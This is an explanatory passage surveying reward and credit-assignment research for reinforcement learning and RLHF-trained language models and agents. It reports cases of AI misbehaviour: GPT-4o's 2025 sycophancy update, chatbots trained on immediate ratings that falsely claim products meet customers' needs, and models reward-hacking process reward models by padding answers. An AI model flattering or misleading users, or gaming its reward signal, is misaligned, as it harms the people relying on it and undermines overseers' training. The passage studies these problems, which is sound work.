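A myopic agent knows only which action the trainer would praise in each state, so the trainer has to micromanage it. A far-sighted agent can also learn where the goal is and plan its own way there, which is a reason to prefer it. To test this, Knox and Stone placed agents that had learned the task in ten cells off the shortest path. Of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. The researchers then blocked the shortest path near the goal. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The test with the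 ten starting cells is less conclusive, because agents with different discount factors may have had different amounts of practice in those cells.

The success of γ = 0.99 depended on updating every cell many times per step, which is impossible in a large task. Most practical algorithms mainly update states near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone built one such algorithm, aVI-TAMER, which simulated routes of up to 40 steps from the current cell. In the continuing task, the aVI-TAMER agent took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. All values started at zero and most feedback was positive, so the agent valued cells it had visited more than distant ones and tended to stay near them. The trainer then had no chance to give feedback near the goal, which might have drawn the agent there.

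In a last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal. A trainer could no longer succeed by punishing everything, because the agent would then enter the pit to end the episode sooner. VI-TAMER again did better in the continuing task than in the episodic one. In the episodic task, aVI-TAMER reached the goal more reliably than VI-TAMER, possibly because a weaker planner is less likely to find a positive circuit. For practical applications, Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning until someone solves the problem of local updates.

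### Praise for doing better than usual

TAMER treats a trainer's feedback on an action as a fixed number to predict. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that the feedback also depends on how the agent has been behaving. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells. In the first two episodes, the dog walked through the forbidden cells, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average feedback for its first step was 9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the forbidden cells, −18.3 if it had taken the same detour and −10.8 if it had taken the best route. The first average differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

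MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage under the agent's current policy, Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The second has an advantage of about 1 and deserves praise if the agent nearly always takes the first, but its advantage falls to about −1 and it deserves blame once the agent nearly always takes the third. The advantage of a good action also shrinks to zero as the agent learns to take it consistently, which would explain why trainers gradually stop praising it.

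Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback f directly to change the policy's parameters θ:

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a|s),

where α is the step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. If f equals the advantage on average, this is a standard method for increasing the long-run return, and it converges to a local optimum. The agent doesn't need to add up later feedback, because the trainer does the looking ahead. COACH also tolerates a generous trainer, since any bonus that is the same for every action in a state cancels out on average.

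Later work follows the same approach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version for deep networks in which the feedback is only −1, 0 or 1, so it gives the direction of the change but not its size. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant called E-COACH converges if the feedback equals the advantage. The proof doesn't show that real trainers can supply advantages. To do so, a trainer would have to know the agent's policy and foresee where each action leads.

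MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned all five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that combined earlier lessons, and it often forgot what it had learned. In one case, the trainer had rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying near a ball. A single, weaker reward for staying then lowered TAMER's prediction for that action so much that the robot moved away. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

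The robot comparison is only a case study in which one of the researchers was the trainer. COACH also had a button, which TAMER lacked, that strengthened a long stretch of earlier actions. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference came from treating feedback as an advantage.

### Preferences based on reward or on regret

Instead of praising single actions, a person can watch two short clips of behaviour and choose the better one. The usual way to learn a reward function from such choices assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip, called its partial return. The probability that they prefer clip 1 to clip 2 is then

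P = logistic(Σr in clip 1 − Σr in clip 2), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The learner adjusts its reward function until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure it by regret, which is how much return the actions in a clip give up compared with the best possible ones:

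regret = Σ[V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] = −ΣA*(s, a),

P = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1).

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The agent that walks away has used two steps and is now two steps further from the goal, so its regret is 4, while the other agent's regret is 0. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the clip in which the agent approaches the goal.

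Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited choices generated by regret, a learner can recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. If partial return generates the choices, this can fail even with unlimited data. Adding a constant to every reward raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the learner can't infer the constant from the choices. But if each step in the example earns 1 instead of −1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. As with the generous trainer, the learner can get the overall level of reward wrong even when it gets the differences between actions right. If each clip contains only one action, the choices also carry no information about γ, because there is no later reward to discount.

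The researchers also collected human preferences in a grid world where an agent makes deliveries. The regret model predicted these preferences better than partial return did, and it led to policies that better matched what people wanted. But it assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task.

Regret compares an action with the best one available, while the advantage used by MacGlashan and colleagues compares it with the agent's usual behaviour. Neither measure exactly fits the dog study. People praised a detour when it followed bad behaviour, even though a detour always has some regret. They also punished the detour when the dog always took it, although the advantage of taking it again is then zero.

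### When a learner mistakes advantage for reward

If people choose by regret but the learner assumes partial return, the function it learns approximates the optimal advantage, A*, rather than the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that treating an exact A* as the reward is harmless, because A* is also the reward that shaping with the ideal potential, V*, produces. The best policy is then the same for every γ.

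A learned estimate of the advantage usually has errors, and the choices do not determine its overall level. Suppose each step in the corridor gives a reward of −1. Walking forward then has an advantage of 0, and walking back from cell 2 has an advantage of −2. If the estimate is 1.5 too high everywhere, these become 1.5 and −0.5, so walking back and then forward again adds 1 in total. An agent with γ = 1 that treats the estimate as a reward will therefore repeat this loop and never reach the goal. A myopic agent still walks forward, because 1.5 is more than −0.5.

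Knox and colleagues compared two agents on 90 small grid worlds, using simulated preferences based on regret. The short-sighted agent picked the action with the highest estimate, while the far-sighted agent maximised the undiscounted sum of the estimates. They predicted that the far-sighted agent would never finish if any loop had a positive total, and would always finish if every loop had a negative one. The agents' performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of those fitted the prediction. The far-sighted agent did better in some of them because its bias happened to suit the task.

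When the researchers shifted the estimates so that the highest in each state was exactly 0, the two agents performed equally well. They don't recommend this correction in practice, because it could change the best policy if people really do judge by partial return. They suggest instead including clips that continue after the task ends, with no further reward. This brought the highest values closer to 0 but didn't remove the bias completely.

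### One reply at a time

The same question arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. People compare two replies to the same conversation, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write replies that score well. Knox and colleagues point out that ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and other systems of the time treated each reply as a separate one-step problem, although a conversation has many turns. This means γ was 0 from one reply to the next.

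The user doesn't respond between tokens, so the action that affects the user is the whole reply, and its score doesn't include anything that happens in later turns. This is easy to miss because, within a reply, the training algorithm passes the final score back to the earlier tokens, as in the exam problems discussed above.

If the score is an ordinary reward, this training assumes either that a reply doesn't affect the later conversation or that the effect doesn't matter. For example, a user might ask for a travel plan without mentioning a budget. A guess is worth 0.6 to the user, who then leaves. A question about the budget is worth only 0.2, but it leads to a plan worth 0.9. The guess has the higher return at γ = 0, and the question has the higher return above γ ≈ 0.44. If raters judge by immediate reward, the usual formula predicts that 60% of them will prefer the guess. If they judge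 by regret without discounting, the guess has a regret of 0.5 and the question has none, so the formula predicts that 62% will prefer the question.

Knox and colleagues prefer the second interpretation. If raters choose by regret, the score approximates an advantage, and picking the highest-scoring reply is the right far-sighted choice. The training code stays the same. They consider this a more consistent explanation of why RLHF works so well, but their evidence that people judge by regret comes from grid worlds. To judge by regret in a conversation, a rater would have to foresee how the user will respond and what the chatbot will write next. If raters tend to overlook the value of a clarifying question, a myopic chatbot will learn to guess what the user means instead of asking.

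A designer who wants the chatbot to plan across several turns can't safely just raise γ, because the comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, which matters once γ is raised. If every reply scores about 0.5, an endless conversation is worth about 50 at γ = 0.99, so a chatbot could earn more by prolonging it than by solving the problem at once. If typical scores are negative, it could earn more by ending the conversation early. Knox and colleagues suggest using the regret model to learn a proper reward function from the comparisons, which would also take γ into account. However, their method requires a new approximation of the optimal advantage every time the reward function changes during training, which they describe as an open research challenge for tasks as complex as those of language models.

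## Should a language model be rewarded for each step or for the result?

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, a program can check the final answer without anyone reading the working. This makes an outcome reward, a single score for that answer, easy to collect. A process reward gives the model more information by scoring each intermediate step. However, someone or something has to judge the steps, and a model in training can learn to exploit bad judgements.

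GRPO can learn from outcome rewards alone, because it compares each answer with the average of its group. If a program gives each of G answers to a problem a reward R of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, every token in an answer receives the same credit:

credit for answer i = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G)/G.

Training makes every token in the answer more likely if the credit is positive and less likely if it is negative. Some versions also divide the credit by the spread of the rewards in the group, which changes the size of the updates but not their direction.

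Suppose someone buys 12 items for 31 euros, with notebooks at 3 euros and pens at 2, and the model has to say how many are notebooks. The right answer is 7. The model writes four answers:

| Answer | Working | Result | Reward | Credit for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | tries the combinations one by one | 7 | 1 | +0.75 |
| B | writes 3n + 2(12 − n) = 31, then subtracts wrongly | 6 | 0 | −0.25 |
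| C | swaps the two prices | 5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| D | writes the same equation as B and solves it, but gives the number of pens | 5 | 0 | −0.25 |

The equation in B and D is correct, but it gets −0.25 both times, so this round of training makes the model less likely to write it. If A contains a false remark that doesn't affect the result, the remark gets +0.75.

These mistakes average out over many groups. If answers that begin with the equation succeed more often than the model's other answers, the equation will eventually receive more positive credit than negative. But this can take a very large number of groups when an answer has hundreds of steps.

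A finer method would score each step by how much it changes the chance of success. Say the model succeeds 25% of the time from the start and 75% once it has written the equation. In answer B, the equation gets +0.5 and the wrong subtraction gets −0.75. These add up to −0.25 for the whole answer, and GRPO in effect gives every step that total.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, show how inefficient uniform credit can be on hard problems. On a set of Olympiad-level problems, more than 80% of the groups contained no correct answer at the start of training. Every reward in such a group is 0, so every credit is 0 and the model learns nothing from it. The researchers also used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find the first error in failed answers. In more than 60% of cases, the error came after the fiftieth step, so the penalty also fell on at least fifty sound steps. They link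 this kind of penalty to models writing too much or abandoning a line of reasoning too early, which researchers have often seen after outcome-based training.

### Who marks the steps?

A process reward model is a network that scores each step of an answer. A designer can use the scores as rewards in training or to pick the best of several finished answers. Early work by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Hunter Lightman and colleagues in 2023 compared this kind of feedback with feedback on the final result. Step scores can reveal faulty reasoning even when the final result is right.

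Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of the training solutions, then trained a network to predict their judgements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%, and estimates that training the network took about 0.001% of the computing used for the original model. That figure leaves out the human marking, which is the main expense. The network only judged finished solutions, so the result doesn't show that step scores work well as rewards while a model is learning.

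A designer can evaluate steps without asking people by letting the model continue from each step several times and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, marks a step as correct if enough of them do. These estimates are noisy. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the typical error is about 18 percentage points, which is larger than the effect many steps have on the chance of success. The estimates also take a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues note that one series of process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, relied on roughly three million continuations.

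A person who checks a step for errors gives a local reward, since the mark doesn't depend on what comes next. A score based on continuations from that step predicts the final result, so it is an early global reward. A wrong step may score well because a capable model recovers from it, and a correct step may score badly because a weak model fails afterward. Zhang's (2026) survey of 69 papers, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, accordingly treats process reward models as one of several methods of credit assignment.

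A third approach learns step scores from final results alone. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the idea that an answer is wrong as soon as any step is wrong. Their network estimates, for each step t, the probability pₜ that the answer contains an error by that point. It then combines these estimates into a prediction for the whole answer,

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_T p_T, with weights wₜ proportional to e^(pₜ/α),

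and training adjusts the network until P matches whether the final answer was wrong. A small α puts nearly all the weight on the most suspicious step, and a large one weights all steps about equally. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, P is 0.87 at α = 0.2 and 0.52 at α = 1, while a plain average would be 0.37.

The researchers first tried using only the highest estimate. The network then learned to recognise errors only at the last step, because the complete answer is enough to predict whether the result is wrong. Arjona-Medina and colleagues described this explaining-away problem for RUDDER. The softer weights avoid it by giving every step some influence on the prediction.

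On ProcessBench, a test of whether a model can find the first error in an answer, the method had an average score of 40.2, against 38.1 for the best competing method and 27.8 for one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. All of them started from the same language model with 7 billion parameters. On the two hardest of the four problem sets, however, at least one competitor did better. The researchers had also used one of the easier sets to choose α. When the networks had to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a problem, the new method averaged 55.2% correct and the next best 54.2%. These tests measure how well a network judges answers, and the researchers did not try using its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

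### Does the final result contain enough information?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how much a learner loses if it never sees a reward for a single step. Their learner has n recorded episodes of H steps each and knows only the total reward of each episode. It chooses a function that assigns a reward to every action in every state, so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. The researchers prove that if someone then uses this function to calculate the value of any policy, the error is at most a constant times

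H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ)/n),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the limit fails. C measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest factor by which the policy takes some action in some state more often than the policy that collected the data.

Episode totals are enough to learn a reward function that ranks policies correctly, even though errors in its step rewards can cancel. The function might value the first half of an episode 0.3 too high and the second half 0.3 too low, and the total would still be right. But other episodes in the data reach the same middle state by different routes. If the function values the second half 0.3 too low, it must value every common route to that state 0.3 too high, or some of its totals would be wrong. It therefore also gives the right total for a new policy that combines one of these routes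 with the same second half.

The theorem assumes that one fixed policy collected all the episodes, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that each state contains everything relevant to what follows. Then outcome labels are worse than step labels by at most a factor that grows as a power of H. Any method that learns from recorded step rewards can instead use rewards learned from outcome labels, provided that the data cover all the policies it might choose.

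How much this matters for language models depends on C. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, the data come from random choices, and the new policy always chooses the same sequence of actions. If the state is just the step number, C is 2. In text, the state is everything written so far, so the last state contains the whole answer. Random choices produce any particular answer once in 2²⁰ attempts on average, so C rises to about a million. Jia and colleagues point out that for models that write token by token, coverage of states is essentially coverage of whole answers. Step labels don't avoid this problem, because the standard guarantees for them also depend on C.

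How fast the required number of episodes grows with H, the number of steps, can matter too. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a task in which the right action at each step is worth (1 + Δ)/2 and the wrong one (1 − Δ)/2. The learner sees only a random overall result of 0 or H, whose average equals the true total, so changing one action shifts the probability of the good result by Δ/H. With Δ = 0.2 and 100 steps, that shift is 0.002, and detecting it takes on the order of 1/0.002², or 250,000, episodes. If the learner instead saw a random reward of 0 or 1 at each step, with the same average as that step's true reward, the same rough calculation gives about 1/0.2², or 25, episodes.

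A learner that collects its own data also has to find good actions in the first place. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for this case that comes within ε of the best policy after a number of episodes proportional to

C_cov × d × H³/ε²,

apart from logarithms. Here d measures the complexity of the candidate functions, and C_cov is small if a single distribution of states and actions covers every policy the learner might try. The true rewards and values must be among the candidates, and those candidates must be rich enough to express the Bellman updates. With step rewards, a comparable algorithm needs fewer episodes by only about a factor of H.

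If C_cov is not small, outcome rewards can be far worse. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which the learner is given the rule for how actions change the state and has to learn only a reward rule with d adjustable numbers. About d²/ε² episodes are enough with step rewards, but with outcome rewards the number grows exponentially with d, even if the learner only has to come within 0.1 of the best policy.

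Adding two informative rewards can destroy information. For example, if the reward is z at one step and the larger of 0 and −z at the next, the total is the larger of 0 and z. When z is negative, the step rewards reveal its value, but the total is always 0. A learner that sees only totals then gets no hint about which way to change its actions, and with many dimensions to search, it may take exponentially long to find actions with a positive total. These tasks last only two steps, so the difficulty doesn't come from delay, just as it doesn't in Bagnell and Ng's traffic-light example.

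Chen and colleagues also warn against fitting a reward function to the totals first and then exploring with it. If the function is wrong about a part of the task that the agent has no reason to visit, the agent may never collect the data that would correct it. Their algorithm therefore fits rewards and values together and favours optimistic estimates that are consistent with the data.

### Step scores that reward padding

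Even accurate step scores can mislead a model if the designer adds them up wrongly. Suppose the reward for each step is the probability of success after it. A two-step solution that always works then earns 1 + 1 = 2, while a ten-step solution that works nine times out of ten earns about 9. Jia and colleagues prove that using Q-values as rewards can produce worse policies in this way.

Advantages avoid the problem. For any policy μ, the advantages A^μ satisfy

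J(π) − J(μ) = E[A^μ(s₁, a₁) + … + A^μ(s_H, a_H)],

where J is the expected total reward and the average is over episodes in which the agent follows π. J(μ) is fixed, so the policy that collects the most advantage also earns the most reward. In the notebook problem, restating the equation leaves the chance of success unchanged and earns nothing.

The policy μ can be poor, as long as the learner counts the advantages of all later steps. A myopic learner would pick the step that would be best if μ took over afterwards. If μ usually gets algebra wrong, that learner may avoid the equation even though it could learn to solve it. RUDDER's early rewards had the same weakness in the walking example, where the agent still expected to quit halfway.

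In practice, a network estimates the step scores, and a model in training can find answers that the network overrates. According to Zhang's survey, PURE, a method from 2025, addresses models' tendency to write safe steps that raise the total without helping to solve the problem. It values a position by the worst step still to come instead of the sum of later scores. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their sum is 1.9. Adding five harmless restatements at 0.9 each raises the sum to 6.4 but leaves the minimum at 0.1.

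DeepSeek-R1 shows that a model can learn long chains of reasoning from rewards for correct final answers. Yang and colleagues give reasons why process reward models are hard to use in such training: it isn't settled what the scores should measure, existing models tend to do badly on difficult problems, and models trained on human marks have suffered from reward hacking. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* also describes training with process reward models as prone to reward hacking. An outcome reward has its own weakness, since it also reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. But when a program checks the result reliably, a model can't increase its reward just by writing steps that look good.

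A designer can combine step scores with a reward for the result by using the scores as a potential, as in Ng and colleagues' shaping method. If γ = 1 and the potential is zero at the end, even bad scores can't give a wrong answer a higher total reward than a right one. A learner that credits each step only with its own score lacks this protection, like the myopic agent that entered the closet. Step scores are therefore safer as a way to divide up the credit for a checked result than as additional rewards.

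### A teacher that scores every token

If a stronger model is available, it can score each token of a weaker model's answer. In on-policy distillation, which the company Thinking Machines Lab described in October 2025, the weaker model (the student) writes an answer, and the stronger one (the teacher) then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token itself. A natural reward for a token a after the text s is

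r = log π_teacher(a|s) − log π_student(a|s).

Suppose the student would write "so" or "but" next with probability 0.5 each, while the teacher would write "so" with probability 0.8 and "but" with probability 0.2. The reward is then log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for "so" and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for "but". Training makes "so" more likely until the student's probabilities match the teacher's and both rewards are 0.

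A myopic objective can work here because the average of this reward is never above zero. The average is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only if the student and the teacher agree. A student that matches the teacher after every text it might write therefore maximizes the average reward both at each step and in total. If the student can do this, γ = 0 and γ = 1 lead to the same best policy.

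The teacher's probabilities can also reflect what tends to follow a token, even though the student looks only one token ahead. Zhang describes a 2024 result by Rafailov and colleagues that, for models trained on preferences, the log-ratio of a token's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model corresponds to a Q-value, up to a term that is the same for every token at that point. Suppose the teacher is the student's own starting model after ideal training on final results, with a penalty for drifting from that starting model. Then r at the start of distillation is each token's advantage under that training objective, multiplied by a constant.

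This kind of reward is dense and takes fairly little compute, because the teacher can score every token in one pass over the finished answer. Sampling eight continuations from each step of a 20-step answer would mean generating 160 more texts, and would yield only 20 noisy scores.

The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, since r measures agreement with the teacher, not correctness. And the two values of γ can lead to different policies if the student is too weak to match the teacher everywhere. In the notebook problem, a good teacher would probably begin with the equation. With γ = 0, a small student that can try combinations but can't reliably solve equations would still earn more for writing the equation first, because later steps don't affect how that choice is evaluated. With γ = 1, its later disagreements with the teacher would count against that choice. The method also requires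 a model better than the student to serve as the teacher.

### Correcting the first mistake

Yang and colleagues use intervention training (InT) instead of step scores. The model compares one of its failed answers with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a single step to replace it. They discard replacements that give away the final answer, then train the model to imitate the correct beginning of its own answer followed by the corrected step, before running ordinary GRPO. For answer B, the model would learn to write the equation and subtract correctly, whereas plain GRPO would have made both steps less likely.

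The researchers tested the corrections on 334 problems that a model with 4 billion parameters had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They let the model continue 32 times from the original wrong step and 32 times from the correction. From the wrong step, 0.07% of continuations succeeded, and the model solved 29 of the problems at least once. From the correction, 1.56% succeeded, and it solved 80. When the model wrote the corrections without the reference solution, 0.17% succeeded, and it solved 47.

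The training set consisted of 1,076 problems on which a correction had led to at least one right answer. The table gives results on four sets of competition problems, in per cent. The first two columns show the success rate for a single attempt, and the last two show how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist |
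|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 |
| GRPO | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| GRPO with hints from solutions | 16.9 | 47.3 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise a gain of nearly 14 points over the original model on IMO-AnswerBench, but GRPO alone accounts for almost 12 of those points. Averaged over the four tests, InT adds about 3 points to GRPO. Their table gives an average gain of about 5.5 points, but that average includes the reward on the training problems, which rose from 13.5 to 28.8. The IMO-AnswerBench figure is based on only 40 problems that the researchers selected.

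InT and the method that uses hints both draw on written solutions, but InT did better on all four tests. Its benefit therefore probably comes from how it uses the solutions, not just from having them. The researchers didn't compare InT with a process reward model because no good one existed for their model. InT in this form also requires a reference solution.

### Agents that act over many turns

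An AI agent that fixes software or searches the web acts over many turns. In each turn, it writes some text, perhaps calls a tool, and reads the result. Zhang reports that agents in one software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. With GRPO, a wrong tool call in the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sensible actions after it.

Several research groups have found that a single reward per task works poorly when the task takes several turns. The ArCHer paper (2024) reports that PPO with such a reward failed to learn good behaviour over several turns. ArCHer's own method succeeded by using one network to estimate the value of each complete turn, then using those values as rewards for the tokens within the turn. The RAGEN paper (2025) describes an "echo trap", in which agents trained with one reward per task settle into repeating the same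 safe actions.

Scoring each turn by trial continuations is much harder for an agent than for a model doing mathematics. A model needs only the text so far to continue a proof from the middle, but to continue a software task from its tenth turn, the designer has to restore the files, the running programs and any websites the agent used. Each reset can take from seconds to minutes. For this reason, AgentPRM, a process reward model for agents, doesn't use trial continuations. It is trained by temporal-difference learning, which corrects the value estimate for one state using the estimate for the next, combined with generalised advantage estimation. The paper reports that AgentPRM needs about an eighth as much data as a process reward model trained on continuations.

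Other methods make better use of existing runs. GiGPO finds states that different runs reached, and compares what the agent did there and how the runs turned out. SWEET-RL trains its judge with information that the agent lacks, such as the reference answer and the rest of the run. CARL updates only the decisions about which the agent was most uncertain, and in its developers' tests it matched full training with 72% fewer updates. Another group uses a program to check turns with a verifiable result, such as a calculation or a database query, and a language model to judge the rest. The group found that combining these two kinds of reward worked better than using either alone.

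Such scores don't necessarily measure how much a turn contributed. Zhang gives an example in which the record shows only the agent's action, 0 or 1, and the task always succeeds. In the recorded runs, a hidden condition, equally likely to be 0 or 1, always matches the action. In one world, action 1 always works and action 0 fails when the condition is 1. In another, action 0 always works and action 1 fails when the condition is 0. Choosing action 1 instead of 0 raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points in the first world and lowers it by 50 in the second. The records look the same in both, so no judge, however capable, could tell from the text which action deserves credit.

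A designer can measure a turn's contribution by saving the complete state before the turn, running the task from there with the agent's action and with an alternative, and comparing the average results. This method gives the most reliable evidence but takes the most computation. Zhang suggests using it on a sample of turns to check the scores that take less computation.

It is hard to say which of these methods is best, because their papers use different models, tasks and computing budgets, and few report repeating the training to see how much the results vary by chance. Among the 42 papers that Zhang examined closely, 1 of 15 on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agents did so. Zhang also found no systematic study of whether a fixed computing budget is better used for many runs with one crude reward each or for fewer runs with careful credit for every turn, and conjectures that careful credit becomes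 more worthwhile as tasks get longer.

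## What changes when a system is trained on users' immediate or later reactions?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a rating is a local reward, because the user rates a single reply, usually before acting on it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

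In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives a more complicated explanation. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. This early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

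OpenAI's tests before the launch had a similar weakness. A small group of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used the product. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users in the test had reacted well. If a test collects the same immediate reactions as the training, it can easily miss harm that users notice only later.

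### Rating advice after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, directly tested what happens when users give their ratings later. In their main experiment, a customer uses a shopping chatbot to help choose one of three products or buy nothing. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but has to ask about it because only the chatbot can see the full list of features.

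The true usefulness of the advice depends on what the customer buys. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays 1,500 dollars when the cheapest suitable option costs 1,000 scores 0.67.

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot disappoints the customer, who leaves with a score of 0. If the chatbot claims that one does, the customer buys it and may give a high rating, but the purchase scores −1. Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating includes a forecast of how useful the advice will be. The customer bases that forecast on what the chatbot has just said, so the chatbot can raise its reward by making the forecast too optimistic.

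In their method, the customer first decides what to buy. A second model then simulates the outcome, for example whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution, and the customer rates the service only after seeing this outcome. The simulation doesn't use the chatbot's sales talk, so exaggeration can't improve the outcome that the rating depends on. The simulation can contain errors, but the chatbot's reply can't increase them.

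Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on what such feedback misses if it covers only N steps after the conversation. If rewards vary by at most D per step, the difference in value between two policies is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹D/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, this is 9 at N = 0, about 1.1 at N = 20, and about 0.05 at N = 50. The proof assumes the evaluator sees real outcomes for those steps.

In training, a language model with 70 billion parameters played the customer, made the decisions and compared pairs of conversations. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for each type of advice, then trained a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, with PPO. On a scale from −1 to 1, the version trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 but a true usefulness of −0.71, which is worse for customers than never buying anything. The version trained with hindsight had a lower rating,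 0.41, but a higher usefulness, 0.18. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately, usefulness was still 0.12.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to use two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether the product met their requirement. They could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

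| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings hardly differed, so a company that looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the more useful chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings did not correlate significantly with usefulness.

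The training also affected performance outside shopping. On one test of factual question answering, accuracy was 41% before training, 38% after training on immediate feedback and 52% after training on hindsight.

Because a model gave all the training feedback, the study shows how the two chatbots affected people but doesn't test training on people's own hindsight. The shopping task suits the method unusually well, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Career advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and a simulation of those years would be much harder to trust. Hindsight feedback also raises a safety objection, because it can reward an agent for steering events towards a good rating.

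### Rewarding a reply for the rest of the conversation

A chatbot can also fail users without misleading them, since standard RLHF scores one reply at a time and gives it little reason to ask for missing details. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply m for how the conversation goes after it:

reward for m = E[R*(conversation so far, m, later turns)].

R* scores the conversation as a whole. It adds a score for the task, such as whether the code works, to a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. To estimate the average, the researchers have another language model play the user and continue the conversation for up to w further turns, with w set to 1, 2 or 3. The estimate leaves out any turns after that, so the horizon is still fairly short.

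In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code at once, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't want. Another reply first asks about the user's preferences. A language model that judges only the immediate helpfulness of the replies rates the first higher. Both replies get zero on a score for working code, since the first reply's code is wrong and the second has no code yet. If the conversation continues for two or three turns, the second reply scores much higher, because the user's answers to its questions lead to the right code.

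The clearest test of the longer window compared rewards on a document-editing task. One version used the same components as R* but with w = 0, so it scored only the immediate reply. It did worse than the versions with a larger w, and increasing w generally improved the results. Wu and colleagues considered w = 2 a good compromise between quality and the amount of computation needed.

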